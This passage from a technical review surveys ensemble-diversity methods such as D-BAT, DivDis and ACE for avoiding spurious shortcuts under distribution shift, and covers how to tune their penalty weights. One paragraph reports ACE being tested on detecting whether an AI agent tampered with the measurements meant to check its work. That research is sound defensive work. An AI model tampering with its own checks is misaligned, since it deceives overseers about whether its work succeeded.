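These figures are for the better of the two models. Pagliardini and colleagues used labelled validation images, mostly from the same distribution as the test images, to choose that model and tune the penalty weight. The results on perfect shortcuts are still striking, because ordinary training scored close to chance and selection could not have fixed that.

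The cause of the gain on Camelyon17 is less clear. The best penalty weight there was 0.000001, the smallest tested. The penalty's gradient on the second model's raw score for an image is never larger than the penalty weight, so it can matter only once the gradient from the training labels is tiny. The ResNet-50 also normally adjusts its internal scaling to the images it processes, so just passing the other hospital's slides through it might have helped. A control with the same slides and a weight of 0 would show whether the penalty caused the gain, but that weight was not tested.

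Pagliardini and colleagues warn that unlabelled images can introduce another shortcut if they look obviously different from the training images. The second model can learn to tell the two sets apart, keep using the background on the training images and reverse its answers on the unlabelled ones. Large networks do this more easily, which is one reason they needed smaller weights.

### Independent answers instead of opposite ones

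Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use cows and camels as their own running example. They object to rewarding plain disagreement, because a classifier that reverses its answers on the unlabelled images disagrees completely with the original while using the same feature. Their method, DivDis, instead pushes the answers towards statistical independence. It trains several heads at once on a shared network, and for each pair it minimises the mutual information

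$$I(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)=\sum_{a,b}P(\hat y_1=a,\hat y_2=b)\,\log\frac{P(\hat y_1=a,\hat y_2=b)}{P(\hat y_1=a)\,P(\hat y_2=b)},$$

estimated over a batch of unlabelled images from the test distribution. This is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. A head that called every unlabelled photograph "cow" would also achieve zero, so an optional second term keeps each head's mix of answers close to a preset one, such as the proportions in the training labels.

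The second stage picks a head. Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled images by how much the heads differ on them, obtain labels for the top few, and keep the head that gets most of them right. If there are two classes and two heads disagree on a photograph, its label shows which head is right, so one labelled photograph of a cow in the desert can distinguish a head that relies on the animal from one that relies on the background. They used 16 labels by default, though one was sometimes enough. Labelling random images also works but wastes labels on photographs that both heads classify correctly. A person could also choose a head without labels from the test distribution, by inspecting maps of the image regions that each head uses.

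When the shortcut predicted the label perfectly in the training data, DivDis with four labels from the test distribution did better than two methods that fine-tuned a model on 128 such labels. On Waterbirds, it improved accuracy on the worst group by more than 15 per cent when Lee and colleagues tuned the methods without background labels. On Camelyon17, it also did better than existing methods that learn from unlabelled data.

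### The mixture in the unlabelled data

Pagliardini and colleagues argue that mutual information is the wrong measure, because it is highest for two models that give opposite answers to every image. Lee and colleagues regard opposite answers as a sign that two models may share a feature. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) shows that each side is right about a different kind of unlabelled data. It describes the data by their spurious ratio, the share of examples on which the spurious feature gives the right answer. The ratio is 0.5 when the data are balanced and 0 when the correlation is completely reversed.

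Benoit and colleagues show the difference with a two-dimensional task. Each point $(x_1,x_2)$ lies in a square. The correct rule puts a point in class 1 if $x_1>0$, and the spurious rule does so if $x_2<0$. The training points come from the upper left and lower right quarters, where the two rules agree. The classifiers are straight lines through the centre, and the first model learns the spurious rule. They train DivDis sequentially here, like D-BAT, to isolate the effect of the losses.

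| Spurious ratio | Second classifier under D-BAT | Second classifier under DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The correct rule | A diagonal line between the two rules |
| 0.5 | The spurious rule reversed | The correct rule |

At a ratio of 0, the unlabelled points all lie where the rules conflict. The correct rule disagrees with the first model on all of them, which is what D-BAT rewards. DivDis instead rewards disagreement on half of the points, since the first model's answer then gives no information about the second's. The diagonal does this, but it is right on only half of the conflicting points. The correct rule would have a mutual information of $\log 2\approx0.69$ with the first model, the worst possible value under DivDis.

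At a ratio of 0.5, the correct rule disagrees with the first model on half of the points, which fits the DivDis objective. D-BAT's objective still favours disagreement on every point, which only the reverse of the first model achieves. That reversed rule is wrong on every training point, so D-BAT learns it only if the penalty outweighs the training loss. Among the lines that fit the training labels, the correct rule disagrees most with the first model, even on balanced data.

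A short calculation shows when the penalty overrules the labels. Suppose the first model is certain of its answers, the two features always agree in training, and a share $r$ of the unlabelled images also have features that agree. A flexible second model chooses the probability $p$ of the true label on such images to minimise $-\log p-\lambda r\log(1-p)$, which gives

$$p=\frac{1}{1+\lambda r}.$$

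On balanced data, $p$ is 0.67 at a penalty weight of 1. At a weight of 4 it falls to 0.33, so the second model contradicts the labels. It is almost 1 at a weight of 0.0001, the value Pagliardini and colleagues chose for Waterbirds. This is probably why they recommend smaller weights when the unlabelled data resemble the training data.

Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern with stacked digits and vehicles. D-BAT did best at a spurious ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5, and moving away from the best ratio lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Tuning the penalty weight and the number of models did not make up the loss. Both methods fell to chance as the ratio approached 1, where the two features always agree. D-BAT can still do well on balanced data. When Pagliardini and colleagues used balanced, unlabelled stacked images from the test distribution, D-BAT reached 94.8 per cent with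 clothing and 73.3 per cent with vehicles.

D-BAT would suit photographs from a region where cows mostly stand on sand, and DivDis would suit photographs with an even mix of backgrounds. Choosing between them therefore depends on the spurious ratio. Estimating that ratio requires knowing which feature is spurious and what the labels are, but these methods are meant for cases where neither is known.

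### The choice of network

Even when the unlabelled data suit the method, many different sets of models can satisfy the requirement to disagree. For example, if the unlabelled data are two photographs, a cow on a beach and a camel on a pasture, the correct labels are "cow, camel". Three models could instead answer "cow, cow", "camel, camel" and "camel, cow". These models are diverse, since any two agree on at most one photograph, but none labels more than half of the photographs correctly. Benoit and colleagues prove that for $n$ unlabelled examples there can be $2n-1$ models like this. D-BAT and DivDis often succeed with only two models, so something besides disagreement must favour useful solutions. Benoit and colleagues attribute this to the network's architecture and pretraining.

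They tested many combinations on Office-Home and on a version of Waterbirds in which the background predicts the training labels perfectly. Choosing the second-best network instead of the best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, and no network was best on both datasets. ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of performance on these datasets. The most accurate network on ImageNet, a vision transformer called ViT-MAE, did much worse than the best choice in every case, and the third most accurate failed completely with DivDis on both datasets.

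Adding more models did not close the gap. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, the best D-BAT model had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1 per cent whether the collection had two, three, four or five models. Benoit and colleagues scored each collection by its best model, so the constant figure suggests that the third, fourth and fifth models never beat the better of the first two. DivDis stayed between 48.4 and 51.7 per cent, and in a further test with up to 64 heads, it got worse as heads were added.

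The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. In one experiment, Benoit and colleagues used two ways of dividing CIFAR-10 images as shortcuts, one easy for a plain fully connected network to learn and the other easy for a ResNet-18. Both shortcuts gave the right label on the training images. In the unlabelled data, they reversed one shortcut at a time and left the other balanced. The table gives D-BAT's accuracy.

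| Shortcut reversed in the unlabelled data | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The fully connected network's | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The ResNet-18's | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The first model learns whichever shortcut its architecture favours, and D-BAT works well only if the unlabelled data reverse that shortcut. An unlabelled dataset that works well with one architecture can therefore be useless with another. The datasets were designed to show this effect as clearly as possible, so it is probably smaller in ordinary data.

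### Hard training images as a substitute

For a broad dataset like ImageNet, nobody has an obvious collection of images in which the shortcuts come apart. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, therefore apply D-BAT's disagreement loss to hard training images. If $c_n$ is the ensemble's cross-entropy on image $n$ and $\bar c$ is the average over the current batch, the image's weight in the penalty is

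$$w_n=\frac{c_n}{\bar c^{\,2}}.$$

Early in training, when $\bar c$ might be 2, an image with a loss of 4 gets a weight of 1. Once $\bar c$ has fallen to 0.5, the same loss gives a weight of 16. Training therefore puts little pressure on the members to disagree until the ensemble is good enough to identify hard images.

Using hard training images instead of unlabelled data changes the original idea, because these images have labels and the prediction loss still trains every member to predict them. The substitution makes sense if some hard images are exceptions to a shortcut, such as a rare cow on sand, but no such exceptions exist if every cow in the training set stands on grass.

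The method is fast enough for ImageNet because each batch compares one random pair of members instead of all pairs, and each member trains only the last two layers on top of a shared, frozen vision transformer. With five members, one pass through the data took 53 seconds with random pairs and 585 seconds with all pairs. The table gives the ensemble's accuracy when averaging its members' raw scores. ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because ResNets misclassify them, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions.

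| Model | Ordinary | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Mild corruption | Severe corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 85.4% | 37.9% | 44.7% | 75.6% | 38.5% |
| 5 members, random pairs | 85.3% | 42.4% | 48.1% | 77.3% | 40.6% |
| 5 members, all pairs | 85.1% | 37.6% | 44.9% | 77.0% | 40.2% |
| 50 members, random pairs | 83.7% | 50.1% | 54.0% | 75.9% | 39.4% |

With random pairs, the averaged prediction improved by 3 to 5 points on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R with five members, and by 9 to 12 points with fifty. Rubinstein and colleagues report that it also beat plain deep ensembles and ensembles with varied training settings. The best single member, chosen in hindsight, only matched the best member of those ensembles.

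It is doubtful that disagreement produced the gain. When training compared all five members on every batch, accuracy on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R fell back to the level of a single network. Rubinstein and colleagues also noticed that selecting members at random sometimes created diversity and improved performance without a disagreement loss. However, comparing all pairs may have made the total pressure to disagree too strong, so a fair test would tune the loss's weight separately for each setting. On top of a ResNet-18, the method had no advantage over a plain deep ensemble. Both scored 20.8 per cent on ImageNet-R, and on ordinary images the method scored 69.6 per cent, compared with 69.8 for the plain ensemble.

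Rubinstein and colleagues propose detecting unfamiliar images with a score that takes the highest probability any ensemble member gives each class and adds these up over all classes. The score is 1 if every member is certain of the same class, and 3 if the members are certain of three different classes between them. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing each kind of image from ordinary ImageNet ones. The iNaturalist and OpenImages pictures show things outside ImageNet's classes.

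| Detector | Mild corruption | Severe corruption | iNaturalist | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, confidence | 0.615 | 0.833 | 0.958 | 0.909 |
| Five members with varied settings, confidence of the average | 0.642 | 0.861 | 0.969 | 0.923 |
| Five members trained to disagree, diversity score | 0.681 | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.941 |

The bottom row combines results from two ensembles, which Rubinstein and colleagues chose for their detection results on the test sets. The ensemble for detecting unfamiliar classes classified 82.9 per cent of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, and the one for detecting corruption classified 1.0 per cent correctly. The corruption detector's five members predicted five different classes for practically every image, including ordinary ones. It may detect blurred photographs, but an engineer would need a second model to classify them. The best detection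 results therefore come from different ensembles than the accuracies in the previous table.

### Disagreeing only where it is easiest

D-BAT trains models to disagree on every unlabelled image, although many of these images may show ordinary cows on grass. The ACE method, from *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), trains its heads to disagree only on the images where they already come closest to disagreeing.

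1. For each unlabelled photograph, multiply the first head's probability of "cow" by the second head's probability of "camel". Do the same with the animals exchanged.
2. Take the $k$ photographs with the highest score in each direction.
3. Treat the disagreeing answers as if they were labels, and train both heads on them, together with the labelled images.
4. Repeat the selection for the next batch.

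Only the selected images are used to train the models to disagree. The engineer sets $k$ through a lower limit on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled images on which the two features disagree. With two features and two classes, the mix rate is one minus the spurious ratio. The limit starts at 0 and rises to its full value during training.

Suppose the animal and the background conflict in 20 of 100 unlabelled photographs, 10 in each direction. A limit of 0.1 selects five photographs per direction, and an animal head and a background head can disagree on all ten with zero loss. A limit of 0.5 selects 25 per direction, so the two heads should agree on at least 30 of the 50 selected. D-BAT would train the heads to disagree on all 100 photographs.

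Daniels and colleagues prove this in general. The correct pair of classifiers achieves ACE's minimum loss whenever the limit does not exceed the true mix rate. It achieves D-BAT's minimum only if the mix rate is 1, and DivDis's only if the features are independent. Independent features have a mix rate of 0.5 when the classes are balanced, but only 0.18 if 90 per cent of the unlabelled photographs show cows and 90 per cent show grass. Training may still not find the correct pair, since other pairs may also achieve a low loss.

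The experiments used six image and text datasets in which two features were perfectly correlated in training, and varied the mix rate of the unlabelled data from 0.1 to 1. The evaluation measured whether the two heads had learned the two features, using test labels to match each head to a feature. With a limit of 0.1, ACE did best when the true mix rate was 0.1. With a limit of 0.5, it did best at 0.5 and above, but poorly below that. DivDis peaked at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as expected from their losses. D-BAT typically scored low at every mix rate, probably because in some of these datasets neither feature was much simpler than the other. Its first model may then mix the two features, leaving no clean alternative for the second.

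On the standard Waterbirds data, where about 5 per cent of training images break the correlation, the heads reached these accuracies:

| Method | Bird, average | Bird, worst group | Background, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 51.1% | 63.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 33.1% | 68.7% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| ACE, limit 0.1 | 88.9% | 53.9% | 74.0% |
| ACE, limit 0.5 | 92.8% | 70.9% | 90.7% |

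ACE with the higher limit only slightly improved on DivDis at recognising birds, and the difference in the worst group is well within the variation between runs. It was much better at training a separate head to recognise the background. D-BAT's 60.2 per cent is far below the 88.7 per cent that Pagliardini and colleagues reported. Daniels and colleagues tuned without labels from the test distribution and used a penalty weight of 0.15, 1,500 times the weight in the original test, so the penalty may have outweighed the training labels.

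To choose the lower limit, Daniels and colleagues suggest training with several limits and keeping the highest one before the validation loss rises noticeably, since a limit above the true mix rate forces the heads to make errors. This worked very well on artificial image pairs and moderately well on photographs, but they knew the true mix rates when they set the threshold for a noticeable rise. They also acknowledge that heads can learn to disagree about something irrelevant while still fitting the training labels.

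In some applications, the direction of disagreement is also known. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on detecting whether an AI agent had tampered with the measurements meant to check its work. Measurements can look good when the outcome is bad, but not the reverse, so the researchers penalised agreement in one direction only. On one of two datasets, ACE's AUC was within one point of the best specialised method's. On the other, it fell further short but clearly beat simpler baselines.

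### Prior knowledge and the final prediction

The methods differ most in what an engineer has to know about the shift before training.

| Method | Unlabelled shifted data | What has to be true of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | Needed | The features disagree on nearly all of the unlabelled data |
| DivDis | Needed | The features are independent in the unlabelled data |
| ACE | Needed | The features disagree at least as often as the chosen limit |
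| Hard training images | Not needed | Some hard training images break the shortcut |

Of the three methods that use unlabelled data, ACE needs the least precise knowledge, because a cautious limit is safe, though it reduces accuracy somewhat when the features often disagree. D-BAT also tolerates imprecise knowledge better when its penalty weight is small enough for the labels to dominate training, but the engineer then has to find that weight.

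Rubinstein and colleagues compared three of the methods on Waterbirds, with four members in each ensemble. The table gives worst-group accuracy for each ensemble and for its best member, chosen with hindsight.

| Training | Best member | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| D-BAT | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| DivDis | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| Hard training images | 83.5% | 80.6% |

DivDis produced the best single member, but its ensemble was nearly 9 points worse than that member. This would be expected if its heads rely on different features, since some heads must then be wrong whenever the features conflict. Training members to disagree on hard training images gave the best ensemble. This test compared all pairs of members, so random pairing cannot explain the result, but the margin over the other two ensembles is only 2.3 points on one dataset.

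D-BAT can improve an ensemble's averaged predictions when neither member is badly wrong. On Camelyon17, Pagliardini and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of a D-BAT pair gave 91.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.9 per cent for an ordinary pair, while the better D-BAT model scored 93.1 per cent. When the shortcut perfectly predicts the training labels, the two members' predictions for the cow on the beach cancel out, so the engineer has to select one member.

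## How should the strength of the penalty be tuned for robustness?

Published penalty weights are of little use as a guide for new ensembles. The best weight was 0.000001 for D-BAT on tissue slides and 0.95 for an ensemble of 256 tiny networks on pictures of clothing, and the two weights multiply different penalties. An engineer has to tune the weight on data, and the result depends largely on which data they use.

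As long as a spurious feature still predicts the label, moving an ensemble member away from it lowers that member's accuracy. Tuning on validation data from the training distribution therefore tends to select a small penalty or none. Tuning on the shifted test data removes this bias but leaks the test labels, which an engineer facing an unexpected shift would not have.

Suppose the background matches the animal in 95 per cent of training photographs. A network that relies on the background is right 95 per cent of the time, and one that relies on the animal's shape is right 90 per cent of the time, whatever the background. The background network scores five points higher in ordinary validation, so it would be chosen. If only 5 per cent of photographs match after the shift, the background network's accuracy falls to 5 per cent, while the shape network's stays at 90 per cent.

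More generally, if a share $q$ of the validation photographs match, the background network scores $q$, and the shape network is selected whenever $q$ is below 0.90. So the validation data don't have to resemble the test shift closely, as long as they break the correlation often enough.

### Which data to validate on

Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed benchmark in 2020 because published comparisons differed in their datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. They chose settings in three ways: with validation images from the training domains, by holding out each training domain in turn, and with a limited number of evaluations on the test domain. With equal tuning effort, no method beat ordinary training by more than about a point on average. On coloured digits, invariant risk minimisation was roughly level with ordinary training when they chose settings using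 the training domains, and about ten points ahead when they used the test domain. Much of a method's apparent robustness can therefore come from the data used to tune it. Hidayat's 2026 results are another reason not to rely on ordinary validation alone.

Holding out a whole domain, such as one hospital or one camera, helps if the correlation is weaker there. If the cows in every region's photos stand on grass, validation on any held-out region will still favour the background network. The method also takes a lot of compute, since testing six penalty weights on five domains means training 30 ensembles for each random seed.

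Simulating a shift takes less work than collecting shifted data. Blurred copies of the validation images are suitable for tuning a penalty meant to protect against image corruption, but blurring doesn't break the correlation between an object and its background, such as cows and grass. When some training images break the correlation, as about 5 per cent do in Waterbirds, an engineer can measure accuracy on such images separately. A validation set of 2,000 images with the same proportion would contain about 100 of them, enough to measure an accuracy near 50 per cent with a standard error of 5 points. Someone has to label the backgrounds first, so this method only works if the engineer already suspects that the models rely on them.

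A small labelled sample from the target distribution is most useful for detecting large differences in accuracy. Sixteen photographs of cows on beaches are easily enough to distinguish a network that gets 90 per cent right from one that gets 5 per cent right. But suppose two penalty weights give ensembles whose true accuracies are 3 points apart, and exactly one of the two ensembles is right on 20 per cent of images. The standard error of the measured difference is then about 11 points with 16 images and 4.5 points with 100. Reducing it to 1.5 points takes about 900 images.

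Trying more settings further inflates the measured accuracy of the one that scores best. If ten settings are equally good and each measurement has an independent error of 2 points, the winner will look about 3 points better than it is. An unbiased estimate of its accuracy needs data that wasn't used to choose it.

### Scoring the ensemble or its members

Engineers often tune one network and reuse its settings for every member. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, point out that this ignores the Jensen gap, the reduction in loss from pooling predictions, because a single network's validation loss doesn't include it. The omission would be serious when tuning a diversity penalty. In the invented example with four members, the members' own error was lowest with no penalty, while the ensemble's error was lowest at a correlation of about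 0.46.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt tuned weight decay, which discourages large weights, rather than a diversity penalty. They also tuned the stopping time and the confidence of the predictions. Choosing weight decay by the ensemble's loss reduced the error from 19.2 to 18.5 per cent on a graph dataset and from 3.31 to 3.16 per cent on a forest-cover dataset. On CIFAR-10 the error hardly changed, and on news articles both approaches gave the same value. Stopping all members when the ensemble stopped improving was better in all four tasks than stopping each member separately. Members trained for longer under the joint rule, but diversity rose in one task, fell in another and barely changed in the other two, so the benefit evidently did not depend on greater diversity.

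Scoring the ensemble requires examples that no member has trained on, and reserving them leaves less data for training. Fredsgaard and Schmidt propose partly overlapping holdouts as a compromise. Each member shares half of its validation set with the member before it and the other half with the member after it. Every neighbouring pair then has examples that neither has trained on, while the rest of the ensemble can train on them. When they used large validation sets for early stopping, overlapping holdouts beat a shared holdout on the graph and forest-cover tasks. For adjusting confidence, a shared holdout of 1 to 5 per cent of the data usually gave the most competitive results.

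Tuning a diversity penalty on pairs of models requires a correction for ensemble size. For squared error and similarly trained members, the expected ambiguity of $M$ members is $2(1-1/M)$ times that of a pair. This factor is 1.6 for five members, so tuning on the pair's loss gives disagreement too little weight and tends to select too small a penalty.

The penalty could also leak information about validation answers. If member 2 has trained on member 1's validation examples, and the penalty compares the two members' outputs on those examples, member 1 learns something about the correct answers. Fredsgaard and Schmidt raise a similar concern about members that share weights. A shared holdout set is safer for members that train together.

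### Why λ is an uneven dial

Diversity does not change linearly with $\lambda$. In the earlier regularisation example for negative correlation learning, more than half of the increase in disagreement occurred above a weight of 0.9. The effect of $\lambda$ also depends on the size of the ensemble.

Hold all members but one still, and let $e$ be the error of their average. The remaining member has error $x$, so the error of the whole ensemble is $((M-1)e+x)/M$. Putting this into Liu and Yao's gradient and setting it to zero gives

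$$x=-\frac{\lambda(M-1)}{M-\lambda(M-1)}\,e,\qquad |x-e|=\frac{M}{M-\lambda(M-1)}\,|e| .$$

If the true value is 10 and four of the five members average 11, the fifth member moves to 10 when $\lambda$ is 0, 9.3 when $\lambda$ is 0.5, 7.4 when it is 0.9 and 6 when it is 1. The table gives the fifth member's distance from the average of the other four, in units of $|e|$.

| Penalty weight | 5 members | 20 members | 100 members |
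|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.99 | 4.8 | 16.8 | 50.3 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 |

With 100 members, 92 per cent of the increase occurs when $\lambda$ is above 0.9. Early work sometimes tried only the weights 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. With 20 members, the distance jumps from 1.9 to 20 on that grid, with nothing tested in between.

Zou derives the same curve for the standard deviation of the predictions,

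$$\operatorname{std}(\lambda)=\frac{M-1}{M-\lambda(M-1)}\,C,$$

by assuming that the ensemble's error $C$ is about the same at every setting. The formula is a guide to the shape of the curve and should not be read as a forecast. All the members cannot move away from the average in the same direction at once. But Zou also measured the standard deviation on three regression datasets with 5, 20 and 100 members. It rose unevenly with $\lambda$, and more so in larger ensembles.

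Self-Error Adjustment, Zou's alternative, uses a different dial. Let $g_i$ be the prediction that member $i$ would have to make for the ensemble's average to equal $y$. The member then minimises

$$\big((f_i-y)-k\,(g_i-y)\big)^2 .$$

At $k=0$ each member is trained to predict the truth, and at $k=1$ it is trained to correct the ensemble's whole error. For an ensemble of $M$ members, the corresponding penalty weight is $\lambda=kM/(1+k(M-1))$. In Zou's formula, the standard deviation rises linearly with $k$. Even steps in $k$ from 0 to 1 correspond to penalty weights of 0, 0.63, 0.83, 0.94 and 1 for five members, and 0, 0.87, 0.95, 0.98 and 1 for twenty. An engineer can use this spacing without changing the training method.

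On nine small regression datasets, Zou reports errors 5 to 17 per cent lower than the best competing method's. On six classification datasets, accuracy was 1.5 to 2.3 points higher. Zou's method still beat negative correlation learning when $k$ stayed between 0 and 1, where both objectives offer the same trade-offs. Zou attributes this to the even spacing.

Step size may also have contributed, because negative correlation learning multiplies the same gradient by $1-\lambda(1-1/M)$. This factor is 0.145 for 20 members at a weight of 0.9, so the members learn more slowly at a given learning rate. Self-Error Adjustment was also tuned over 21 settings, compared with 11 for negative correlation learning, and Zou describes no validation set separate from the test data. None of the tests involved a distribution shift. Values of $k$ above 1 correspond to penalty weights above 1, which carry the risks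 that Jeffares and colleagues identified.

### Setting a target diversity

An engineer can also choose how diverse the ensemble should be and let the coefficient adjust. Wang, Liu and Pan (2025), in *Learning Intractable Multimodal Policies with Reparameterization and Diversity Regularization*, do this in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Their program is a single network that picks different actions when it receives different random inputs. Its diversity $D$ is the average logarithm of the distance between two such actions, and training rewards it with a coefficient $\alpha$. They update the coefficient by gradient descent on

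$$\alpha\,(D-\hat D),$$

where $\hat D$ is the target. If diversity is below the target, $\alpha$ rises, and if diversity is above it, $\alpha$ falls.

For an ensemble with a Jensen gap $G$ and a target $\hat G$, the corresponding update would be

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta(\hat G-G)\big).$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 1, a target of 0.10 and a measured gap of 0.06, the weight rises by 0.04. With this update, the engineer doesn't have to work out the uneven relation between $\lambda$ and diversity. The weight also needs an upper limit below 1, because it would keep rising if confident members could not reach the target.

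The target still has to be chosen. In their maze tests, Wang and colleagues tried several settings for each algorithm and kept the most diverse one that still reached the best success rate. They then put obstacles on the shortest routes or removed half of the goals. Their most diverse program performed best in every maze. The test counted a program as successful if any of its five attempts succeeded, which resembles scoring an ensemble by its best member. It does not show that an average of varied predictions would be more robust.

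Daniels and colleagues use a similar rule to choose ACE's limit. Such a rule makes sense when the training data are underspecified, but it would stop too early in the example with scores of 95 and 90 per cent.

### A temperature instead of a weight

Şuteu and Şerban (2026), in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, control diversity in members that share almost the whole network. Each member has its own output layer and its own set of scales between 0 and 1, which say how strongly it uses each shared feature. If $s_m$ is member $m$'s scale for a feature, its share of that feature is

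$$p_m=\frac{e^{s_m/\tau}}{\sum_n e^{s_n/\tau}},$$

and training adds $\lambda\sum_m\log p_m$ to the loss for each regularised feature. This sum is largest when all shares are equal, so minimising it makes some members use the feature more and others less. The temperature $\tau$ controls how hard it pushes. With two members whose scales are 0.6 and 0.4, the push is about 76 times as strong at a temperature of 0.1 as at 1.

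In a temperature sweep on CIFAR-100 with three networks and three seeds per network, an intermediate temperature gave the best balance of accuracy and calibration in every case. Members' scales also grew more alike as the Jensen gap shrank, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.97. An engineer using this design can therefore monitor diversity from the scales, without labels or predictions.

Şuteu and Şerban argue that the temperature determines where training settles and that $\lambda$ hardly matters. Their analysis of the penalty supports a weaker claim, that temperature changes the force on the scales but not the possible end points. In single runs, raising $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.1 changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. They tested this only at a temperature of 0.1, where the force is already strong, so $\lambda$ may matter more at higher temperatures. They also used temperatures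 of 0.5 and 1.0 for pretrained networks, so an engineer would still have to tune the temperature.

They tested corrupted CIFAR-100 images as well. These figures are for four members at the most severe level.

| Network | Ensemble | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | Deep ensemble | 49.0% | 0.167 |
| WideResNet | Shared network | 52.6% | 0.065 |
| ResNet-50 | Deep ensemble | 35.7% | 0.221 |
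| ResNet-50 | Shared network | 34.5% | 0.202 |

The shared design was clearly better with the larger network and slightly less accurate with the smaller one. The temperature stayed at 0.1 in both cases, so the intermediate optimum has been shown only for ordinary test images, and the best temperature for corrupted images could be higher or lower.

### Tuning after training

If the members already differ in useful ways, an engineer can leave the penalty alone and change how much each member counts. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, introduce a method called HyRe that does this with a few labelled examples from the target distribution. If member $k$ makes $L_k$ errors on them, its weight is

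$$w_k=\frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}} .$$

In the earlier example of one robust network and four that rely on the background, the plain average gives "cow" a probability of 0.27 for the cow on the beach. After one labelled beach photograph, which only the robust network classifies correctly, that network's weight rises from 0.20 to 0.40 and the weighted average rises to 0.44. After a second such photograph, the weighted average is 0.65 and the ensemble predicts "cow".

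HyRe uses many output heads on one network and adds a fixed random network to each head to keep them different, without a diversity penalty. Lee and colleagues found that the best head, chosen with hindsight, beat the plain average of the heads in four tasks where the training data left the goal unclear. They then built a reward model with 100 heads, which added only 0.03 per cent to the size of a language model with 2 billion parameters. With five labelled preferences from each of 18 target distributions, it was more accurate than the previous best reward model of that size. Some of this gain probably came from the labels themselves. Reweighting the heads also beat retraining the network when labels were scarce.

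Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, choose weights without any labels from the target distribution. They start from labelled reference data and ask how quickly an ensemble's loss could grow if the mix of classes changed. Let $R(w,q)$ be the Brier score of an ensemble with weights $w$ under class mix $q$, and let $a$ be the loss an engineer is willing to accept on the reference mix. The fragility is the smallest $\kappa\ge 0$ for which

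$$R(w,q)\le a+\kappa\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{for every } q,$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new mix is from the reference one. The method finds the mix that hurts most, which gives extra weight to classes with high loss, then improves the weights for that mix and repeats.

Suppose one ensemble has a loss of 0.10 on cows and 0.50 on camels, another has 0.32 and 0.38, and the reference mix is half cows and half camels. The first has the lower average loss, 0.30 compared with 0.35. If $a$ is 0.40, the second has a fragility of zero, because no mix can push its loss above 0.38, while the first has a fragility of about 0.16. If $a$ is 0.32, the method rejects the second ensemble because its average loss exceeds $a$.

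Cetinkaya and colleagues combined eight existing language models. The table compares their method with weights tuned for average loss and with weights from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which targets the worst case in a chosen set.

| Test | Average loss | DRO | Low fragility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, hardest class only | 28.3% | 32.5% | 36.3% |
| Question types, hardest class only | 67.1% | 69.9% | 72.0% |
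| Toxic comments, worst group | 56.8% | 57.7% | 59.7% |
| News headlines, worst year | 76.8% | 75.6% | 77.2% |

The large gains in the top two rows warrant caution because each of those test sets contains a single class, so a model that always predicted that class would score 100 per cent. The comments and headlines are more realistic tests. The method led by 2 points on the comments but by only 0.2 on the headlines, where two other methods scored 77.0 per cent. Its average accuracy was 0.4 to 2.8 points higher than that of the best single model across the four datasets.

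The acceptable loss $a$ can also be tuned. On film reviews, raising it improved accuracy on the hardest class, with a peak near 0.9, but lowered accuracy on the ordinary mix of classes. The guarantee covers only changes in that mix. Photographing cows on beaches, for example, changes the images within a class, so the method would miss that shift unless somebody divided the reference data by background as well as by animal.

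### A tuning protocol

Nobody has tested the following protocol as a whole. Each step states what supports it.

1. Decide whether the ensemble's average or one selected member will be used, and tune for that. The Waterbirds results support this, since DivDis produced the best single member but not the best ensemble.
2. Set aside ordinary validation data, at least two shifts for tuning, and another shift for the final test. If the suspected problem is a reversed correlation, at least one tuning shift should break it. DomainBed shows that the choice of validation data can decide a comparison. The number of shifts is a judgement.
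3. Train at a penalty weight of 0 and at several positive weights, with at least three seeds each. For negative correlation learning, space the weights evenly in $k$, which Zou's measurements support. For other penalties, start with factors of ten and then search more finely. That is an inference from how widely the best weights vary.
4. Train independent ensembles with the same number of members and with the same total compute. If the penalty makes each training step 1.5 times as expensive, five penalised members cost as much to train as seven or eight ordinary ones. Give the independent ensembles an equal tuning budget. Experiments support including them, since independent seeds beat every penalty weight in the language-model test. Matching the tuning budget is a matter of fairness.
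5. At every weight, record the mean member loss, the Jensen gap, the ensemble's loss and its accuracy on the worst tuning shift. The first three follow from an exact identity, and Fredsgaard and Schmidt's results support scoring the ensemble jointly. Using the worst shift is a cautious choice that no experiment here has shown to be best.
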